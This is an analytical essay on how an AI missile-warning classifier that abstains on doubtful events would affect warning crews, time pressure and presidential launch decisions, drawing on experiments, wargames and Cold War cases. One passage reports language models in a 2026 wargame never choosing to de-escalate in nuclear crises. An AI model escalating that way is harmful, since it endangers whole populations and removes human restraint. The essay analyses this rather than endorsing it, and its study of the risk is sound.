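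Experience with similar software may reduce the effect. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, missed treatments were 2 points higher after an abstention than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The difference still suggests that crews should see many abstentions in training before they see one on duty.

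### Showing the flag without the label

An earlier experiment on a simpler task was more encouraging. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. They used 80 photographs on which a classifier had deferred, chosen so that its best guess was right for half. Each participant judged 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both.

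Participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs with no message and on 61.9% when they saw only the note about deferral. The researchers thought the note led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. They did not report response times and recommended that later studies collect them, so it is unclear whether the note slowed people down.

Showing the guess lowered accuracy. Based on the published averages, people who saw both the note and the guess were right about 59% of the time, so the guess cancelled most of the benefit of the note. When the guess was wrong and appeared without the note, accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than chance. A correct guess gained participants 5.1 points and a wrong one lost them 8.7. This favours a flag that replaces the label over one that accompanies it. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for "confidence-scored alerts" seems to favour the opposite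 design, since a doubtful label would stay on the screen with a low score.

Jabbour and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the tasks. Each photograph came with one yes-or-no question, which the AI either answered or did not. The clinicians had to reason from an incomplete set of answers. A warning officer who needs the number, type and destination of several missiles is in a position more like the clinicians'. The Serengeti participants also knew throughout that a model was involved, so the 58.4% does not measure how people would have done without AI.

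People also tended to fail on the same photographs as the machine. When participants could not see the classifier's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had guessed correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. An analyst looking at the same infrared data as a warning classifier may likewise find the same sunlit cloud ambiguous. Referring a doubtful event to the analyst would then be useful mainly if the analyst has something the classifier lacked, such as another sensor or a telephone line to the sensor site.

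Combat-identification aids give soldiers an answer comparable to an abstention. The aid sends a signal to a target and reports a friend if a transponder replies. If nothing replies, it can report only "unknown", and the target might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Suppose half of all targets are friends, the rest are enemies, and 90% of friends reply. An "unknown" then means an enemy about 91% of the time (0.5/0.55). If only 50% of friends reply, it means an enemy about 67% of the time. Soldiers therefore need to know the reply rate to interpret an "unknown". A warning crew would likewise need to know how often the classifier abstains on real launches and how often on harmless events.

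### The advice that follows an abstention

An abstention can also change how people treat the machine's next answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received a recommendation every time. The other group was told that the adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers picked at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

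Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, those who had encountered abstentions switched to the advice on 53.3% of answers, compared with 38.2% for those who had not. Among the other participants, abstentions seemed to reduce switching from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants' self-rated skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

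The abstentions seem to have kept self-rated experts from disregarding the advice. On decisions they had first got wrong, the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates before any abstention, 60.6% and 56.7%. Afterwards, the group that had met abstentions accepted 67.2%, while the group that always received advice fell to 41.4%. Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes abstained, but this explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

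Warning officers probably consider themselves experts. If they behaved like the self-rated experts in this experiment, they would pay more attention to a classifier's labels if it sometimes abstained. This did no harm in the experiment because every recommendation was sound. But a missile classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence, and officers who had come to trust it because it sometimes abstained might be less inclined to question that label.

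### Long runs of harmless events

Most of the events that a warning classifier declines to classify will be harmless, and an analyst who has dismissed dozens of them might dismiss a real launch too. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People searching for a target miss it more often when it makes up no more than about a tenth of what they see. Researchers have found the effect in airport-security and breast-cancer screening.

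*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined whether deferral could cause this problem and found the opposite. Its 226 online participants each sorted 150 images of galaxies, all of which a classifier had deferred, into smooth and non-smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images for one group, 50% for another and 10% for a third. Participants were right on 62% of the smooth galaxies in the 90% group, 72% in the 50% group and 79% in the 10% group, though the difference between 72% and 79% was not significant. People did worse on whichever class was common, and their accuracy did not change as the task went on.

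The researchers' tentative explanation comes from studies of multiple-choice exams. A student who has answered "B" several times in a row starts to doubt the pattern and changes a correct answer. In the unbalanced groups, the longer a run of identical answers had been, the more often participants were wrong when they broke it. An analyst who behaved this way would raise more false alarms.

The prevalence effect still seems the better guide to an attack on North America. The galaxy sorters had no reason to expect a lopsided set, whereas a warning officer knows that almost every event is harmless and would not be surprised by a long run of them. The rare galaxies also appeared 15 times in a session, while an officer will probably never see a real attack in a whole career. Warning crews see several missile launches even in a quiet shift, so officers have plenty of real examples for judging whether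 a plume is a missile but none for judging whether it is an attack.

Pesenti and colleagues also found that classifiers deferred rare cases disproportionately often. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays of which about 3% showed a collapsed lung. When deferring a tenth of all new images, these classifiers deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs were equally rare among the new images, they would make up about 12% to 16% of the deferred images, roughly four or five times their overall share. An analyst who knew this would have a reason to look more closely at an event the machine declined to classify. The researchers suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed.

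### How people use advice when hurried

Watch teams have about three minutes between the first satellite data and the first confidence report, so experiments under time pressure are the most relevant. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they had to choose a medicine for a sick alien. Some had no AI, some saw its recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and a fourth group got a random mixture of all three. Half the participants had no timer, and the rest saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could run over it. The best medicine scored 1 and an adequate one 0.5, and the AI's recommendations averaged 0.70.

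| Assistance | Score, no timers | Seconds per puzzle | Score, with timers | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | 0.51 | 44 |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.74 | 41 |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.76 | 55 |
| Random mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 0.73 | 54 |

People who got no advice took 10 seconds longer than people who saw advice first when there were no timers, and 3 seconds longer when there were. Both differences are small enough to be chance. With timers, the score of people without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51, while the score of people who saw advice first barely changed. This suggests that a hurried person who gets no answer from the machine finishes about as fast as one who sees its advice first, but gives a worse answer.

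An earlier experiment in the same paper did not show that loss. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those working without AI scored 0.59 when hurried and 0.58 when not. After working against the clock, people kept their fast habits even in the blocks without timers. That might explain why the two experiments differed, and it would also matter to a warning crew that drills against the clock and then has time to think on quiet shifts.

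People agreed with bad AI advice more often under time pressure. When the AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best, people who saw it before answering gave the same answer 41% of the time without a timer and 59% with one. For people who answered before seeing the advice, the figures were 36% and 44%.

The mixed group's situation was the closest to working with a classifier that sometimes abstains. When hurried, its members did better on the puzzles without advice than people who never had any. But their advice was missing at random and without explanation, whereas officers who saw a flag on a warning display would know that the event was hard to classify. Without timers, the mixed group also followed bad advice shown first more often than people who saw such advice on every puzzle. Similarly, abstentions kept self-rated experts listening to their financial adviser. With timers, the difference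 between the puzzle groups disappeared. The extra trust people place in a machine that abstains may therefore affect their decisions on a quiet shift but not in an emergency, when they already rely on it heavily.

Professionals also relied more on the machine under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology staff a 10-second countdown for half of the images, and reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Wrong advice led staff to abandon a correct judgment 19 times in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. More experienced staff relied on the AI less.

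According to Rosbach and colleagues, other studies disagree about whether hurried people rely on machines more or less. In an experiment cited by Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time for a person's first judgment had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time to revise that judgment after seeing the advice usually reduced it. Officers who received a label at the last moment might therefore ignore it, even if they would have followed the same label two minutes earlier.

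The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The puzzle solvers earned $7, and the best in each condition won another $3. No experiment can create the fear of a nuclear attack, and the results don't show whether that fear would make officers rely more on the machine or distrust it.

### What a flag does to three minutes

The following calculation compares the time a crew saves by not having to check a wrong label with the time it loses by starting from raw data. Suppose that a crew needs r seconds to judge a doubtful event from the raw data and v seconds to check a label that the classifier has put on the screen. The label is wrong with probability e. If the crew catches every wrong label and then starts again from the raw data, showing the label takes v + er seconds on average. With an abstention the crew takes r seconds. Abstaining is therefore faster only when

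e > 1 − v/r.

If judging from raw data takes 90 seconds and checking a label takes 60, abstaining saves time only if the label would be wrong more than a third of the time. If checking takes 30 seconds, the label would have to be wrong more than two thirds of the time. A classifier that gives yes-or-no labels and has accurate probabilities cannot have an error rate that high, because its more probable label is wrong at most half the time. For such a classifier, abstaining saves time only if checking a label takes more than half as long as judging from raw data.

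Crews also miss some wrong labels, and they spend no time correcting errors they don't notice. If a crew follows a share k of wrong labels, a decision with the label shown takes only v + e(1 − k)r seconds. With k at 59%, the figure for hurried puzzle solvers, and the same 90 and 60 seconds, the label would have to be wrong more than 81% of the time for abstention to be faster. A command that judged flags by speed alone would probably drop them, even though some of the time saved would come from crews overlooking mistakes.

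The case for abstaining rests on accuracy. Suppose that the crew judges correctly from raw data with probability s and always accepts a correct label. It then makes an error with probability ek when it sees a label and 1 − s when it does not, so abstaining produces fewer errors when

e > (1 − s)/k.

The table shows how often the label must be wrong before hiding it helps.

| Crew's accuracy from raw data | Crew follows 41% of wrong labels (unhurried) | Crew follows 59% of wrong labels (hurried) |
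|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24% | 17% |
| 80% | 49% | 34% |
| 70% | 73% | 51% |

Time pressure makes crews follow more wrong labels, which favours abstaining, but it may also make them worse at judging from raw data, which favours showing the label. If it lowered a crew's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the threshold would rise from 24% to 34%, and the classifier should abstain less often in an emergency than in calm conditions. If the crew's accuracy held at 90%, the threshold would fall to 17%, and the classifier should abstain more often. The rates at which people followed wrong labels come from alien puzzles and include people who would have chosen the same answer without help, so the true thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

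The three minutes also limit when the classifier can abstain. If the crew needs 90 seconds to check the raw data and another 60 to agree on a grade and send it, a flag must appear within 30 seconds of the first satellite data. If the classifier waited a minute for a clearer plume and then abstained, the report would go out 30 seconds after H+4, or the crew would have to skip part of its check. A driver faces the same problem when an automated car suddenly hands back control, because the driver must look up and work out what is on the road before responding.

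Crews can avoid most of this delay by working on the raw data from the start and treating the classifier's label as a second opinion, so that an abstention wouldn't send them back to the beginning. Puzzle solvers who answered before they saw the advice worked in a similar way. When hurried, they needed 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, scored about the same, and followed bad advice less often. The people who relied most on the AI gained the most. In the mixed group, their accuracy on hard puzzles was 70% when the advice came after their own answer and 55% when it came first. Taking a third longer over a full assessment might be too much for a crew with three minutes, though officers, unlike the puzzle solvers, can share the work.

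A crew starting from raw data does not have to read all of it. In *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied people who had to classify targets from several features under time pressure. The researchers turned the participants' shortcuts into simple rules, which classified targets better than strategies that used every feature. A crew might likewise do better by making two or three decisive checks, such as whether a second satellite has detected the plume, than by hurrying through all the data.

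Everyone in these experiments judged their cases alone. A warning crew can divide up the checks and ask staff at the sensor site what they see, but each officer who sees a flag may also assume that someone else is dealing with it. A command could measure r, v, s and k by giving its own crews labels in some simulated attacks and flags in others. Officers who knew that an attack was simulated might still respond to labels and flags differently from officers who thought it was real.

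## Whether an uncertain warning leads leaders to hold back or to launch

A warning that the crew cannot resolve by H+4 may still be unresolved when the president has to decide at H+17. Its effect on the president depends partly on what the classifier would otherwise have reported. Abstaining removes a reason to fire if the label would have been "launch", and a reason to relax if it would have been "no launch". Falcone and colleagues expected a major nuclear power to use false data mainly to hide real missiles, and a weaker state or terrorist group to use it mainly to fake an attack. If the classifier abstained when it received such data, leaders would worry more when real missiles were being hidden and less when an attack was being faked, and both changes would bring them closer to the truth.

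Evidence about how leaders would react comes from survey experiments, wargames and a few historical cases, none of which involved an abstaining classifier. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends that governments support more experimental wargames because subtle changes, such as shorter timelines or different levels of confidence in a prediction, may have large strategic effects.

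### The case for restraint

Until the deadline, a president who waits can still launch, but nobody can reverse a launch order. Waiting therefore does little harm while new evidence may still arrive. At the deadline, with p, F and M as in the radar example, launching has the lower expected harm only when

p > F/(F + M).

If a mistaken launch and a failure to launch under a real attack are equally harmful, launching is justified only when p, the probability that the attack is real, exceeds 50%. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad, p must exceed about 91%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 99%. Suppose a flag lowers the president's estimate of p from 95% to 60%. A president who considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad should now hold back, but one who considers the two harms equal should still launch.

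Supporters and critics of prompt launch both think a president should wait when the evidence is ambiguous. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters argue that a president can already delay and that advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous information for an all-out Russian attack. Critics reply that time pressure could still lead to a mistaken launch, and that a president without the prompt option would have to wait for better information. They disagree about how a president would behave under pressure, which the formula cannot predict.

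### How officials respond to stated uncertainty

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether precise probabilities make people more or less willing to act. In the study, 407 national security officials and 1,458 people recruited online read short descriptions of proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some participants saw the probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw them as numbers, such as 65%. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and for waiting for more information.

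The online participants' support for the operations was an average of 0.45 points lower when they read numbers. Among the 208 officials at the National War College, who judged all three scenarios, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The other 199 officials judged only a hostage rescue in which the hostages had a 65% chance of being at the site. With numbers, their support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The War College group's largest drop also came on that version of the rescue, so the effect on officials may be limited to similar scenarios.

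The experiment compared words with numbers, not doubtful warnings with firm ones, and it had no deadline. It is relevant because a report of "undetermined" contains no number. If vague wording makes people slightly readier to act, "undetermined" could produce less caution than "about 50%". The word is also ambiguous, since one set of guidelines for US intelligence analysts, reproduced by Friedman and colleagues, uses "undetermined" to cover both "possible" and "unable to assess". A president would need to know whether the officers had found the evidence balanced or had been unable to weigh it.

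The watch team could estimate a probability itself, but people are often too sure of the numbers they choose. In a second experiment, participants estimated the probabilities of statements about foreign policy, and those who used numbers expressed more unjustified certainty than those who used words, especially if they were poor judges of probability. Training may help. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved how they judged uncertainty.

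Officials also care about why an assessment is uncertain. In Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, 223 officials judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The researchers varied the probability in each scenario by 15 points, along with how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The table gives the officials' average support for gathering more information before acting, on a scale from 1 to 7.

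| | New information could change the assessment | New information was unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagreed little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when new information could change the assessment, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it could not, they were much less willing to wait unless the analysts disagreed. In Blair's schedule, if the classifier abstains at H+3, radar evidence is still several minutes away, which is a good reason to wait. By H+15 the radar evidence has arrived, and little more can come before the deadline. If presidents react like these officials, they will become less willing to wait just before they have to decide, unless their officers still disagree.

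Two presidential decisions fit this pattern. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria was a military facility. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President Bush that he had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because he could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. The site's reactor was years from producing weapons material, so waiting did little harm. In 2011 President Obama ordered the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, although the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. By then intelligence officials had run out of ways to learn more, and the occupants might leave. A president at H+17 would be closer to Obama's position, but a mistaken nuclear launch would be far worse than a mistaken raid.

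### Restraint in Cold War wargames

No leader has ordered a nuclear attack in war since President Truman in 1945, and senior American officials also tended to hold back in simulations. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the records of 26 political-military wargames that the US government held between 1958 and 1972. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, players cited the danger of retaliation in 12 games, the limited military usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

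Ludvik thought about a quarter of Pauly's classifications were debatable. He also noted that Pauly described most scenarios in only a few words, so readers cannot tell whether the players' restraint was surprising. In a "Poland crisis", for example, nobody may have had much reason to consider nuclear weapons. Still, the senior players were much more cautious than students who played similar games in the 1960s, which suggests that surveys of the public may overstate how readily leaders would launch.

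These reasons for restraint apply only partly to launch on warning. Fear of retaliation restrains a leader whose country has not been attacked, but if a warning is real, the enemy's missiles are already in flight and holding back cannot stop them. Launching on a false warning would provoke the retaliation that the players feared, so leaders who doubt a warning have more reason to hold back than leaders who trust it.

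Language models have behaved differently in this kind of game. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes a simulation from early 2026 in which three models played national leaders in nuclear crises. Under acute pressure, none of them chose to withdraw or accommodate the other side. But as War on the Rocks pointed out, such wargames provide data on language models, not on what a president would do.

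### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, decided that the alert was false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, Petrov could overrule the system because he understood how it worked and knew that it could fail. They also consider a Soviet retaliatory strike almost certain if he had reported an attack, but this assumes that none of his superiors would have doubted the report. An abstaining classifier would have helped only if it had assigned low confidence to its wrong answer, and one as confident as the 1983 system would have labelled the event "launch" at any threshold. Such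 a classifier might even have made Petrov's decision harder, since an officer used to seeing flags on doubtful events might take the absence of a flag as a sign that the warning was real.

### The case for escalation

An enemy preparing to attack might jam a radar, blind a satellite or feed false data into the warning system, and any of these could make a classifier abstain. Officers who know this may treat an abstention as a sign of attack, as NORAD did with unexplained sensor outages during a crisis.

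Leaders could reasonably infer from an abstention that an attack is more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier abstains on 10% of harmless events and 40% of real attacks, because attackers interfere with the sensors. An abstention is then four times as likely during an attack. If the probability of attack in peacetime is 0.1% before the abstention, it rises to only 0.4%. If officers in a crisis already put it at 20%, it rises to 50%. The abstention would then bring a president who considered a mistaken launch and the loss of the missiles equally bad to the threshold for launching.

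Declared American policy gives some support to reading an abstention as a possible sign of attack. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems, including non-nuclear ones, among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. An abstention is much weaker evidence than a confirmed attack on a sensor, since clouds, faults and unfamiliar rockets can also make a classifier abstain. But in a crisis, officers might have only minutes to find the cause.

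Russia's published policy lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against the country as a condition for nuclear use. On a plain reading, a warning that the system could not classify would not meet this condition, so the policy favours restraint. However, Russian leaders decide what counts as reliable. If radar detected missiles after a satellite classifier had abstained, the leaders could reasonably decide that the radar evidence was enough.

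Time pressure may also push a president toward launching. Falcone and colleagues argued that having the option to launch under attack creates pressure to use it, because a president who lets the deadline pass will have to answer for the consequences. The formula above gives the same threshold at H+10 and H+17. The approaching deadline removes the option to wait, but does not make a doubtful warning more likely to be true. Real leaders may not reason this way. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that emotions can affect nuclear crises in ways that a rational calculation does not predict. The warning procedure also favours a quick answer. Hayden described the American command system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

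### Teams that feared for their command systems

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether fears about a vulnerable nuclear command system lead to nuclear use. Over two years, 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized one of its regions. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: learning that the neighbour could probably disable the team's ability to launch nuclear weapons with a cyberattack, learning that the team could do this to the neighbour, learning both, or learning neither.

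| What the team learned | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side could disable the other's launch system | 28% | 0% |
| The neighbour could disable theirs | 28% | 0% |
| They could disable the neighbour's | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could disable the other's | 38% | 11% |

Teams that knew only about their own vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put nuclear forces on alert. About 60% of their players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. This counts against the idea that doubt about a command system makes leaders strike before they lose it, but the evidence is limited by the number of teams. If the 115 teams were divided evenly, each condition had about 29.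 A group of that size could easily produce no cases of nuclear use if the true rate were several percent, and would produce none about one time in twenty if the rate were 10%.

The players' reasons also apply only partly to a doubtful warning. Some held back because they suspected that their own weapons would not work, but a classifier's abstention would not stop a president's missiles from working. Players who called nuclear weapons a Rubicon, or thought of them for a "second strike only", were rejecting the first use of nuclear weapons. A president who believed a warning might regard launching on it as retaliation, which those players had not ruled out. If the warning were false, however, the launch would be the first use in the war. The teams also had about three hours for the two scenarios, and no missiles were in flight.

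The vulnerable teams also responded in other dangerous ways. Some gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, and some planned to automate launch, which would reduce the benefit of a cyberattack but make an accidental launch more likely. In a scenario where each side could disable the other's system, one team ordered some of its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. A commander under such an order might take an unexplained flag from a warning classifier as evidence of an attack on the command system and launch. Another team, which had both a vulnerability and a cyberweapon, decided to assume the worst about its own system and attack the neighbour's launch controls to gain time.

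Misplaced confidence seemed more dangerous than doubt. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had learned that they could disable the neighbour's launch system with a cyberattack. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only this advantage used it, although the description warned that nobody knew how long it would work. More than 30% of the teams without the cyberweapon also included one in their plans. Schneider and colleagues concluded that players overestimated their own cyberweapons and sometimes played down their vulnerability. Confidence in a weapon differs from confidence in a warning, but the result suggests that a classifier's confident errors deserve at least as much attention as its abstentions.

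### What an adversary learns from hesitation

An adversary who knew that doubt delayed an American response might find attacking more attractive. Falcone and colleagues described an attacker who launches real missiles and uses cyberattacks to increase uncertainty. The president hesitates until the deadline has passed, and the attacker destroys American missiles that might otherwise have escaped. A classifier known to abstain on jammed or altered data would give the attacker an easy way to create that uncertainty.

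Survey evidence gives this argument limited support. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two public samples to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might help it. In some versions, Russia had a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically if those countries crossed a stated line. In each study, automated threats seemed more credible or more effective than human-controlled ones on at least some measures, but the results were inconsistent. If removing human hesitation makes a threat more credible, advertising hesitation might make one less credible. However, the experiment tested threats meant to keep other countries out of a war. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory, which is the situation launch on warning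 addresses.

A state loses less deterrence by hesitating to launch if more of its missiles would survive an attack. Suppose an attacker expects the president to launch on warning with probability L, and a share s of the silo-based missiles would survive if the president did not. The expected share of those missiles available for retaliation is then L + (1 − L)s. If doubt lowers L from 50% to 30%, this share falls by 0.2 × (1 − s).

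| Share of silo missiles that survive an attack | Expected share available if L = 50% | Expected share available if L = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |

The figures are invented and leave out submarines and bombers, which would retaliate whether or not the silo-based missiles escaped. If silo-based missiles carried a quarter of the warheads that could retaliate, even the fall from 55% to 37% would remove only about 4.5% of all those warheads. According to Falcone and colleagues, simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. The deterrence objection is therefore weak for the United States, and stronger for a state with few submarines at sea and few missiles that could survive an attack.

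That kind of state may also be the most tempted to automate launch to make up for its hesitation. Horowitz and colleagues expected countries that feared losing their ability to retaliate to accept riskier forms of automation, and some of the vulnerable teams in the wargame did so. Those teams wanted the other side to know about the automation, so that an attacker would be less confident that disabling the command system would prevent retaliation. An automated launch system that used data from the same warning sensors would bring back the danger of a mistaken launch that abstaining was meant to reduce.

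An abstaining classifier can deter or invite attack only if adversaries know about it. A government could announce that it uses one but keep the thresholds and the causes of abstention secret. Adversaries would then know that the government takes precautions against false alarms, but not how to trigger an abstention. They might still discover the thresholds through espionage or by watching how the government's forces respond to unusual test launches.

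### Conditions that set the direction

If the doubt persists, the American default is to ride out a possible attack, which favours restraint. The Soviet Perimeter system had a different default. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that once officers had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no communications link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. Losing contact with the leadership therefore brought the system closer to launch, but only after a detonation, so a doubtful satellite warning could not have triggered it.

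Nazir and Imtiaz support a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which unusual data would automatically slow the command system down. This makes sense for launch orders, but it could backfire for alerts, because a slower alert leaves officers less time to check the warning.

The political situation affects how officers interpret an uncertain warning. In the invented example, the same abstention left the probability of attack at 0.4% in peacetime but raised it to 50% in a crisis. Crises also produce more false information. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, after India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, an AI-generated recording of a Pakistani commander announcing a nuclear alert spread online faster than intelligence services could check it. Officers who had just received such a recording might be less willing to treat an unexplained flag as harmless.

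The size of the apparent attack and the survivability of the forces affect how much a state loses by waiting. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as losing all the silo-based missiles, launching makes sense only when the probability of attack exceeds about 91%. If half of the missiles would survive, the harm from waiting falls by half and the threshold rises to about 95%. If the attack threatens only a twentieth of them, the threshold rises to about 99.5%. A small attack on national leaders or command centres is an exception because it might prevent any organised response. If a classifier correctly identified missiles but abstained on their number or destination, the president could not tell which of these situations applied.

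Finally, a flag can include the reason for the abstention. The table extends the invented example to show how much the reason could matter. It assumes that abstentions attributed to sunlit cloud are half as common during attacks as at other times, and that those attributed to jamming are 20 times as common.

| Stated cause | Probability of attack after the flag, peacetime (0.1% before) | Probability of attack after the flag, crisis (20% before) |
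|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 50% |
| Sunlit cloud | 0.05% | 11% |
| Jamming | 2% | 83% |

Even after a jamming flag in a crisis, a president who considered a mistaken launch ten times as bad as losing the missiles should not launch, because the 83% probability of an attack is below the 91% needed to justify it. The flag would still justify reversible steps, such as moving the president to safety. A stated cause also lets officers say what evidence could settle the question and when it will arrive, and this information made officials in the survey experiment more willing to wait. But the classifier would need to identify causes reliably. If an enemy could make jamming look like sunlight on a cloud, the flag would name the wrong cause and reassure officers during a real attack.

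## Changing the deadline instead of the classifier

The H+17 deadline in Blair's schedule is set to give crews time to launch silo-based missiles before warheads hit them. A president who could order a delayed strike, or who did not need those missiles, would have more time to resolve an abstention. Some strategists would instead automate part of the response, because they expect warning times to shrink.

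### A delayed order that the president can cancel

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, argued that presidents who doubt a warning see only two choices, launching at once or doing nothing. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed a third, "decide under attack". The president would order submarines, any bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles to strike a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order before the strike. If the attack was real and killed the president, the crews would strike anyway. A president who survived could change the order to fit what had happened. Winnefeld would keep immediate launch for when the president is certain.

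A delayed order also has a later deadline, because it only has to reach the crews before the first warheads land. Blair allowed about three minutes from the president's decision to the end of the transmission, so if warheads arrive at H+27, the president could decide as late as H+24. That would double the time to deliberate, from seven minutes to 14, and leave nine minutes after the latest radar confirmation. A missile from a submarine off the coast could reach Washington much sooner, so a president who feared one would have to give the order earlier.

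Nearly all the evidence that could settle a flag would arrive before the order took effect. By about H+30 the warheads will have either landed or not, so a three-hour delay would still leave the president two and a half hours to cancel. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, would wait for a confirmed impact or for more sensors to agree. At the end of their story, the fictional sergeant is relieved because he can report a warning and then keep checking it.

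The drawback of a delayed order is that it makes launch the default, so the missiles leave unless somebody cancels the order. Winnefeld considered the risk of a mistaken strike tiny, because it would take a false warning, a launch order, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the president's incapacity with no successor at hand.

Whether the risk is small enough depends on how doubtful the warning was. As before, let p be the probability that the attack is real and F the harm of a mistaken strike. Let u be the chance that a real attack leaves nobody able to order retaliation, D the harm of not retaliating at all, and w the chance that a cancellation fails. Giving the delayed order is better than giving no order when

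puD > (1 − p)wF.

The table shows how reliable the cancellation would have to be if u is 30% and a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as failing to retaliate.

| Probability of a real attack | Highest acceptable failure rate for the cancellation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 33 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 33,300 |

A peacetime abstention that leaves the probability of attack at 0.1% is therefore a poor reason even for a delayed order. People may also disagree about the value of D. Someone who sees no point in retaliating once deterrence has failed would set it close to zero, and would want the option of a delayed order only because it might deter an attack. Winnefeld stressed that adversaries must know about the option.

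His estimate works best if false warnings and lost communications are unrelated. Falcone and colleagues conceded that an adversary might cause both by planting a convincing false signal in several systems, then cutting communications once the president had given the order. They expected other channels to remain open because no real attack would have damaged them. If a classifier abstains because of jamming, officers should check that they can still reach the crews before recommending a delayed order.

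### How many missiles would survive a wait

A president who waits loses the silo-based missiles that the attack destroys. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* presents simulated Russian attacks on 400 American silos with one, two or three warheads per silo, and with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles. In the largest attack, Russia aims three warheads at each of 214 silos and four at each of the other 186, for a total of 1,386. Falcone and colleagues estimate that hundreds of the missiles would probably survive. They also cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads per target after such a strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting.

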